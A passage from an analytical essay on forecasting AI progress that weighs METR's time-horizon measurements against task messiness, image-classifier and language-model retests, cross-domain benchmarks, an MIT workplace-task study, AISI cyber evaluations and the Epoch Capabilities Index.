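Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR itself regards those tasks as more like real work, so he argues that this result should have been the headline. METR's results support him on how capable the models were at the time, and the lower figure is a better guide to what they could do at work. His objection is weaker against the trend. If scores on the messier tasks are lower but rise just as fast, that suggests models will reach a given score on them later, and the 30% was the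 highest score among models released up to early 2025.

The larger problem is that METR had hardly any very messy tasks. The mean messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They therefore compared tidy tasks with slightly less tidy ones, and none of their tasks was as messy as the work that matters most for forecasts of automated research.

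The result is hard to extend to a research paper, which would score six to twelve points above the average task. If each point lowered the success rate by eight percentage points, a system with 90% success on ordinary tasks of that length would fall to 43% at the lower end of that range and below zero at the upper end, which is impossible. If each point instead lowers the odds of success by a constant factor, it is equivalent to about half a doubling, and the level gap would be three to six and a half doublings. At a four-month doubling time, that would mean a delay of one to two years. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that the effect stays the same at scores that no METR task had.

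The score also weights all 16 properties equally, although coordinating with other people may matter much more than a limited budget. A program scored every task, so the comparison can't show what happens without automatic scoring, and the lack of automatic scoring is the main reason to expect a growth gap. Most of the models also came out before developers started using large amounts of reinforcement learning, so their similar trends don't rule out a growth gap among newer models.

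### Retests of image classifiers and language models

Researchers had studied a similar question with image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. For years they compared classifiers on the same test images, mainly from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and a smaller collection called CIFAR-10. Many suspected that the steady gains came partly from tuning classifiers to those images.

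Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the classifiers kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new one, so there was no sign that progress was slower on the new images.

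The drop came mostly from small differences in how Recht and colleagues selected the images. They had asked people whether each candidate image matched its label. When they kept only images on which nearly everyone agreed, average accuracy was about two points higher than on the original test. Accuracy on two test sets built from the same pool of candidates can thus differ by the equivalent of several years of progress.

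*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) reports the same close relation in many other cases, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On a suitably stretched scale, accuracy on the new data was close to a straight-line function of accuracy on the old, for classifiers with many different designs and training methods. The relation was much weaker for some artificially distorted images and for detecting tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. In the tumour case, classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on hospitals in the training data differed widely on the new one.

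The relation can also change when developers change how they train. In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned internet images instead of ImageNet's labels. It matched an older classifier's 76% on ImageNet, but scored 60% on sketches of the same kinds of object, where the older one scored 25%. The new training method shrank the gap between ImageNet and sketch scores. Heavy reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could instead widen the gap between language models' benchmark scores and their performance on other tasks, and years of stable results from before the change wouldn't help anyone predict it.

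Language models show a similar pattern when they are retested on new tasks that closely resemble the old ones. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions. The leading models' scores fell very little.

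Larger changes to the tasks produce larger drops in scores. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) altered 279 competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked, and the score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 points. Some of the drop may be because the altered problems were harder, but models also tended to apply the original method even though it no longer worked.

A change in what counts as success can matter even more. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release and had experts grade the written proofs. Models that did well in contests with numerical answers mostly scored below 5%, and the best reached about 25%. In July, four months after the olympiad, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs that earned gold-medal scores at the International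 Mathematical Olympiad. These were different systems, so the comparison doesn't give a growth rate, but it shows that a large gap in scores can close quickly once developers work on it. Proofs may be an unusually favourable case, since experts largely agree on whether one is correct.

The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 are even less like checkable work. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models produced useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Fitting a time horizon requires some successes, so when every attempt fails, we can tell that the level gap is large but not how large. To estimate a growth gap, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models.

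## Does the same growth appear in other kinds of task?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) uses public data to compare growth rates in several kinds of work. METR picked nine existing benchmarks where it could estimate how long the tasks take people and many leading systems had published scores.

### Estimating a horizon from a published score

METR kept its usual logistic curve but added a floor for lucky guesses:

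p(t) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% on a test with four options. The other symbols mean the same as in METR's original formula, where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated the horizon h and β together when a benchmark had separate results for easy and hard tasks. Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For those, METR set β to 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and calculated the h that would produce the published score.

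The assumed slope, β, affects the growth rate as well as the level. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people ten minutes, and the best score rises from 50% to 80% in a year. If β is 0.6, the horizon grows from 10 minutes to 50, doubling about every five months. If β is really 0.3, the horizon reaches four hours and the doubling time is half as long.

The shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's on METR's own suite. They were less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini a far longer horizon there than the detailed results supported.

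| Kind of work | Benchmark | Source of the human times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | METR's own suite | mostly timed attempts | about 100 minutes, doubling about every 4 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, mock AIME | one researcher's attempts and estimates | roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling about every 3 months on the mock AIME |
| Contest programming | LiveCodeBench | the same researcher's rule of thumb | roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
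| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | times from two experts per question | roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen or a website | OSWorld, WebArena | recorded human demonstrations | 40 to 100 times shorter, with a similar doubling time |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driver-assistance system | distance, at assumed speeds | doubling about every 20 months |
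| Questions about videos | Video-MME | length of the video | no meaningful horizon |

### Similar growth at very different levels

Computer use had by far the shortest horizons. METR puts the gap at 40-fold to 100-fold in different parts of its post, and at about 50-fold for March 2025. A gap of that size is between five and seven doublings, or around two years at the usual pace. Inaccurate clicking may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failed attempts it examined. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where systems can read a text version of the page.

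METR's computer-use data end in March 2025, and scores have risen a lot since then. Anthropic reported 42% on OSWorld for Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, 61% for Sonnet 4.5 in September, and 73% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. People scored 72% in the original study. If all the tasks were equally long and β were 0.6, the rise from 42% to 73% would mean that the time horizon doubled every four months. METR's software horizons grew at least that fast over roughly the same months, so computer use was improving quickly but not catching up with software. Because OSWorld's tasks are short, matching people on them doesn't show that a system could handle a day of such work.

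Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the driver having to take over) as success on an hour-long task. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, on average k minutes apart, the system's horizon, the length of drive it completes half the time, is k · ln 2 minutes. An average of 60 minutes therefore gives a horizon of 42 minutes. With a doubling time of 20 months, the horizon grows eightfold in five years, whereas with a doubling time of four months it would grow more than 30,000-fold.

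The Tesla figures come from surveys and apps that drivers use to log their trips, and drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. The 20-month doubling time may therefore reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving in general. Still, this is the only series in METR's comparison that comes from everyday use instead of a benchmark, and it shows the slowest growth.

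The evidence for a gap in level in computer use is fairly strong, because two- or threefold errors in the human times can't account for a 50-fold difference. Smaller differences mean little, because the human times aren't always comparable. Those for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, are for engineers who know the code, while those for METR's own suite are for newcomers, who can take many times as long.

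The evidence for equal growth is weaker because the estimates depend heavily on guesses about how long the tasks take people. For LiveCodeBench, METR's Thomas Kwa used his own times from practising for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. METR notes that the benchmark's slope would match that of its own suite only if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times. METR considers a 40-fold ratio unlikely, but such a ratio would cut the estimated doubling time by more than half. For MATH, Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right.

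Some trend lines are also based on few models, because METR fits them only to models that set a new record, and leaderboards often leave out strong models. The LiveCodeBench data start with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model. Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have scored much higher, so the series probably starts too low and rises too steeply.

METR advises readers to treat each result as noisy and rely on the overall pattern. Averaging over benchmarks reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for how the benchmarks were selected. Researchers tend to publish a benchmark when systems are about to make progress on it, and METR could use only benchmarks with many published scores. A field in which AI had made no progress would therefore probably have had too little data to be included.

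METR concluded that even where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes at a time, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. For computer use, going from two minutes to a working week would take about ten doublings, or a little over three years at four months per doubling. But computer use was the only domain in the study with such short horizons. METR says it therefore doesn't know whether weak domains generally catch up or stagnate.

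### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI systems. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At β = 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

Video-MME failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 82% of the questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although no video in the benchmark is longer than an hour. People don't need to watch a whole video to answer a question about it, so METR also tried CG-Bench, which marks the footage relevant to each question. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark's 3,000 questions, and success fell by less than one percentage point each time the length of the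 relevant footage doubled, which is compatible with no effect.

The likely reason is that a question about a long video doesn't require more steps than one about a short video. METR similarly wouldn't count searching ten million words for one fact as a long task in its own suite, because many people could each search a part. In debugging, by contrast, each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

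Price isn't a good substitute for task length either. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with their real fees, and o1's success wasn't significantly related to the fee. This surprised METR, because the skills seem close to those in its own suite.

Task length can also stop predicting success once models become good enough. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 Turbo did much worse on slow questions than on quick ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on the slow ones. The few questions such a model still gets wrong may be badly labelled or difficult for reasons unrelated to time.

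### Twelve thousand workplace tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to find tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and 63% of the catalogue qualified. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of these tasks, each up to about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. The published results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

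For each example, five of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 each wrote a reply of at most 700 words. The raters were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They didn't know the replies came from AI. They estimated how long the task would take a person and rated each reply from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 meant the manager could use the reply without edits, 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the initial data because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems.

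Across all models, 60% of the 60,845 ratings were 7 or higher, 50% were 8 or higher, and 27% were 9. Success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair, where the study covers only tasks with a written component.

Task length made little difference to success. A task ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower, and in roughly half of the 22 job families the researchers found no significant effect of length. When they analysed METR's data in the same way, the log odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) fell four times as steeply as tasks got longer.

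Newer models did better on both short and long tasks. The leading systems' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide. They contrast it with a crashing wave, in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. MIT FutureTech's short summary, *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), describes crashing waves as the exception.

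The difference from METR's results probably has more to do with the format of the tasks than with the field of work. Computing and mathematical jobs are similar to the work METR tests, yet the effect of task length in those jobs was almost as small as in the full sample. Raters estimated that these tasks would take people 20 hours on average, but the models had to produce only a page or two of text, and nobody had to run a program to see whether it worked. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that self-contained prompts leave out work that involves opening files, using software or talking to people repeatedly. These activities may be what makes long tasks hard.

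The human times may also be inaccurate, since nearly all the raters estimated them after reading the replies. Random errors in these estimates would make task length look less important than it is. But the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, which the researchers consider implausible.

### How a shallow slope shortens the doubling time

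Mertens and colleagues also calculated a doubling time. It came out at 2.7 months, shorter than most of METR's estimates, even though success on any given task was rising slowly. The doubling time depends on two quantities:

D = β / r

Here β is how much the log odds of success fall when a task becomes twice as long, and r is how much newer models raise them each month. A doubling time can be short because models improve quickly or because length hardly matters. The comparison below uses METR's average slope of 0.6 with a four-month doubling time, and converts the MIT results to the same units:

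| | METR's suite | Workplace tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log odds per doubling of length (β) | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Rise in log odds per year (12r) | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Doubling time (D) | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| Success after a year on a task that starts at 50% | 86% | 59% |
| Time to go from 10% to 90% on one task | 2.4 years | 12 years |

On the workplace tasks, the horizon doubles faster but success improves only a fifth as fast. Even if models almost stopped improving, a flat enough curve would still give a very short doubling time, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

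A shallow slope also makes the horizon unstable. In the fit for all 41 models, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours if a reply has to be minimally sufficient, between two and three hours if it has to match an average worker's, and a fraction of a second if it has to be better. The success rates for the three standards, 60%, 50% and 27%, are a much more sensible summary of the same results. METR's cutoff for a meaningful horizon was a slope of 0.25 per doubling, three times the slope here.

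Extrapolating the doubling time makes the problem worse. In mid-2024, models succeeded on 60% of tasks that take an hour and a half. If the task length at which they succeed 60% of the time doubles every 2.7 months, by mid-2030 it will reach about 80,000 working years for one person. Mertens and colleagues instead extrapolate the success rates, and project that by 2030 leading models will produce minimally sufficient work on 88% to 97% of tasks, depending on length, and work of average quality on 85% to 96%. The success rate for average quality could be nearly perfect by 2035.

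Both forecasts use the same fitted trend. The projection of success rates is easier to interpret because it stays within the range of task lengths that people rated. It still assumes that progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025. Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. They also warn that a different curve could change the dates for very high success rates. The projection covers only whether a manager would accept a written answer, not whether a company could hand over the job.

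### A growth rate that changed within months

Cybersecurity tasks are close to METR's software tasks, and METR's suite already includes some of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has its own set of narrow cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but leaves open whether this is the start of a faster trend.

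Over two years, a doubling time of eight months gives eightfold growth, and one of 4.7 months gives 34-fold growth. AISI's estimate of the doubling time in a single domain changed by that much in three months. Differences of a few months between the doubling times in METR's cross-domain study are therefore weak evidence that one field is progressing faster than another.

The revised estimate is close to the 4.2 months that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives for METR's software tasks over the same period. This supports extending METR's growth rate to a related field, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both series come from the same models, which developers train on programming and cybersecurity together.

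AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a system has to carry out a long attack. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be luck. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts, so the attack with fewer steps was harder.

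### Where the growth rate carries over

In programming, contest mathematics, science questions and cybersecurity, where a program can check most answers, doubling times have been roughly two to six months in recent years. Computer use has grown at a similar rate from a much lower level, though the evidence for the period after March 2025 consists of scores on short tasks. For these fields, a forecaster can reasonably start with METR's growth rate if she estimates the level separately and allows that the doubling time may be wrong by a factor of two.

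Self-driving is the clear exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. On written workplace tasks, success grows slowly despite the short doubling time, so a forecast based on METR's rate would be badly misleading. Naam argues that even in AI research, horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

Several other kinds of work have no usable horizon. Video length and freelance fees don't predict success well enough to give one. Kinniment and colleagues' task of designing AI evaluations has none because every attempt failed. For physical work, METR's study included RLBench, in which a simulated robot arm carries out 18 short tasks, but METR says task-by-task results are still needed to check whether length predicts difficulty there.

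METR also points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that its benchmarks don't test. Mertens and colleagues include management, but only tasks that fit into a short written prompt. Models produced an acceptable reply to these 56% of the time.

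## Do benchmark scores reflect one general ability?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. If a single underlying ability produces this pattern, any good sample of tests would track it. Forecasters could then do without benchmarks for management or nursing, because progress in programming would show roughly how fast the shared ability is growing. This is probably the best argument for extrapolating from a few task families.

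Psychologists have debated a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who were good at one school subject tended to be good at the rest. He proposed a general factor, g, which affects the result of every test:

x = λ · g + s

Here x is someone's score on a test, g is their general ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on g, and s is everything specific to that test, including luck. If g explains most of the differences between people's scores, a handful of tests is enough to estimate it and predict how someone will do on others. A forecast of AI progress is only sound if, in addition, newer models improve because g rises. Developers can instead raise s by training for particular tests, which raises scores without improving untested abilities.

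### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The ECI gives each model one number for its general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which is similar to item response theory but uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · (C − D)))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope, α, for each benchmark. C is the capability of model m and D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a model again scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most to solving most of them. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, the slope is shallow.

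Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model B has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is also 2, and the formula predicts a score of 88% on the easier one. Ho and colleagues estimated all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer scores, since such models do little to link the benchmarks.

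Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public version uses a stretched scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Under this method, splitting a benchmark in half would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The method probably also makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are. Few models have done well on them yet, and a score near zero is weak evidence of how far a model is from solving the tasks.

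### The projection to October 2028

The capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The rise was close to a straight line, although release dates play no part in estimating the scores. One year's gain is about the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts them into METR's time horizons, in minutes:

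h = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

One unit of capability makes the horizon 40 times as long, so 0.55 units a year means a doubling about every four months. (Naam mentions a similar rule of thumb for the public scale, in which five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.) For some well-known models, the formula gives these results:

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
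|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The formula is off by a third at most, but this test favors it because Ho and colleagues fitted it to METR's estimates for many of the same models.

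Extending the trend by three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Adding three years of growth at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year to GPT-5's score and applying the formula reproduces both ends of the interval, if a week has 168 hours. But the same calculation at 0.55 units a year gives about 8 weeks, so the central figure of 17 seems too high for that interval. In 40-hour working weeks, the interval is 11 to 125 weeks, and the recalculated central estimate is about 33.

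This interval reflects only the uncertainty in the slope. It doesn't include errors in the conversion, which Ho and colleagues fitted to horizons of a few hours at most and then applied to horizons of many months. It also doesn't include changes in the growth rate, which they mention might occur because growth in computing power slows or AI speeds up research. In a test on past data, the trend up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models spread.

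Extending the trend by eleven months gives a horizon of about 19 hours for September 2026. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's newer suite is a working week, which is twice as long.

### How many abilities do the scores contain?

The ECI assumes that one number is enough to describe each model's ability. Researchers can test this with factor analysis or the related method of principal component analysis. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures the most of what remains, and so on. If one ability drives all the scores, the first component should capture a large share of the variation and the others should look like noise.

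Early studies produced conflicting results. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The same year, Ilić found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance among 1,232 models on a public leaderboard. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests and test-takers. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need different tests.

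Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. Every listed benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the weights were fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

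The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, and the rest were consistent with noise. Models that score high on the second component are good at using computers and doing office tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest. The ECI's errors have a similar pattern. The index underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and overestimates the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

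The estimate that the first component captures half of the variance may be too high. Most models haven't been tested on every benchmark, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the results of the five most similar models. This probably makes the scores look more consistent than they are. Even a much larger share wouldn't show what produces the component.

### One ability or many that grow together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, all the tests depend on one underlying ability, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

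Unrelated abilities can correlate strongly across models simply because they all improve over time. Suppose developers improve each of ten unrelated abilities by one point a month. Models come out evenly over three years, and each model's score on each ability varies randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of three points. Any two abilities will then have a correlation of 0.92 across the models, and the first principal component will account for 93% of the variance. This component just tracks release date, so the correlation would be zero among models released in the same month.

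Real models have more in common than their release dates. Larger models tend to do better at most things, and developers train on much of the same internet text and copy one another's methods. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor. A common cause such as size or data can still help a forecaster because it may also improve untested abilities, but it stops helping when progress starts to come from another source.

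The truth could also lie between the two worlds. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability, if people have many small skills and each test draws on many of them. If each test uses a random half of the skills, any two tests share about half their skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. With twenty such tests, the first component would account for 53% of the variance, close to what Epoch AI found. In this case, progress would carry over to a new test that draws on the same pool of skills, but not to work that depends on skills outside it.

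Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy data for each industry if progress in one field improved all the others. This isn't conclusive either, because training on many specialised tasks might itself produce a broad ability.

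### Correlated scores can have different trends

Even a real general factor among test-takers doesn't guarantee that all abilities improve at the same rate. People who do well on one part of a human intelligence test usually do well on the others. But the political scientist James Flynn documented that between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions about what two concepts have in common and only about two on arithmetic. Extrapolating the first trend to arithmetic would have greatly overestimated the gain, even though the two scores were correlated at any given time.

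AI results may include a similar case. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has a weight of 0.26 in Epoch AI's first component, slightly more than the main part of FrontierMath. Yet Epoch AI found acceleration on its measures of programming and mathematics but not on the second version of WeirdML. WeirdML gives models no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setting. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

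OpenAI's perplexity figures are another example. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. For years, models that predicted text better also did better on other tasks. But according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose from 1.60 to 2.65 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The perplexity figures are rough, because models divide text into units in different ways and OpenAI tested them on little text. If they are roughly right, a forecaster who used perplexity to measure general ability would have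 missed most of the progress on benchmarks.

### Abilities without a benchmark

Factor analysis can only find factors in the scores included in it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably overrepresent mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of economically useful work. If researchers added good tests of negotiation, patient care and running a team, the new scores might fit the first component or form new ones. Adding more mathematics benchmarks would only make the first component look stronger.

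A benchmark that all models fail can't affect the result either. If every model scores zero, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other benchmarks. So far, every model has failed METR's task of designing AI evaluations. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models do badly on open-ended tasks. A task that all models fail can enter the analysis only once some of them succeed at it, and by then developers may have started to train for it. The evidence for a general factor therefore leaves out the abilities that lag furthest behind.

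Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that tests something unusual and isn't in any model's training data, and checking whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which could make exceptions to the general pattern look more common than they are.

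### When two indices agree

Forecasters sometimes treat the ECI and METR's time horizons as independent evidence. Ho and colleagues found that growth in their own series, the ECI, sped up in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. They note that METR's doubling time also appeared to fall in 2024, a similar acceleration by a factor of 1.75.

The agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of METR's tasks produced the whole acceleration. It is much weaker evidence that AI progress in general sped up, because both series depend heavily on tasks that a program can score, and faster progress on those tasks alone would accelerate both. Averaging two estimates with independent errors of equal size reduces the typical error by 29%, but by less than 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The method Ho and colleagues used to search for accelerations also falsely reported one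 38% of the time on average in simulations without any acceleration.

Anthropic's internal index, which METR used to study the company's acceleration, is a modified copy of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a short online profile of the institute, the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable. The internal benchmarks add new evidence, but outsiders can't check how far they go beyond well-specified tasks.

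METR's November update also includes an index, the MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues explain how they model it in an appendix. Because the update is about AI research, if the MCI and the ECI rose together, that would support a forecast about AI research more than one about nursing.

### Predicting results outside the index

The best reply to these objections is that the index can predict results that didn't go into it. METR's time horizons aren't among the index's 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then predicted the horizons of the others with an R² of 0.85.

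Single benchmarks mostly predicted horizons less well than the broad average. GPQA Diamond reached an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models to compare. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. The broad average did better even though SWE-bench Verified consists of software problems and METR's tasks are mostly software too. This suggests that the benchmarks share something useful for prediction beyond the skills of one field.

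How strongly the index's predictions support a single ability depends on which models it can tell apart. METR's time horizons follow release dates closely, so release dates alone would also have predicted them fairly well. Ho and colleagues compare the index with individual benchmarks but not with release dates. A more demanding test would be to predict which of several models from the same month has the longest horizon. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another on the index. That is roughly one doubling in time horizon, which is about METR's usual margin of error for a single model.

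The index also reproduces the scores used to build it quite well, with an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks that have more than 40 results. This shows that one number summarises the existing scores well, but the fit isn't a prediction, because those scores helped determine the number.

The test that the ECI predicted successfully resembles many of the benchmarks in the index. This result supports using the ECI to estimate the time horizon of a model that METR hasn't measured, with an error of perhaps a factor of two. Nobody has shown that the ECI can predict results on a test of patient care or management, where a forecast of general AI depends most on the general factor.

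In the contingent world, progress could still be broad. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can include in training, and expects capabilities to keep improving across the board as long as growth and investment pay for the work. But developers would have to pay for each improvement separately. To predict AI performance in a profession without benchmarks, a forecaster would need to know when developers will find it worthwhile to collect training data for that profession, which the ECI trend doesn't show.

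## What do measurements on real work show?

Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development concern research tasks inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders had to infer from benchmarks how well AI systems do these tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. It published more detailed figures in November, and Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Because researchers needed the results, the tasks include vague requests and rely on unwritten background knowledge, both of which benchmark designers try to remove. But nobody controls which tasks researchers delegate, and their choices change from month to month.

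### How OpenAI counts tasks and successes

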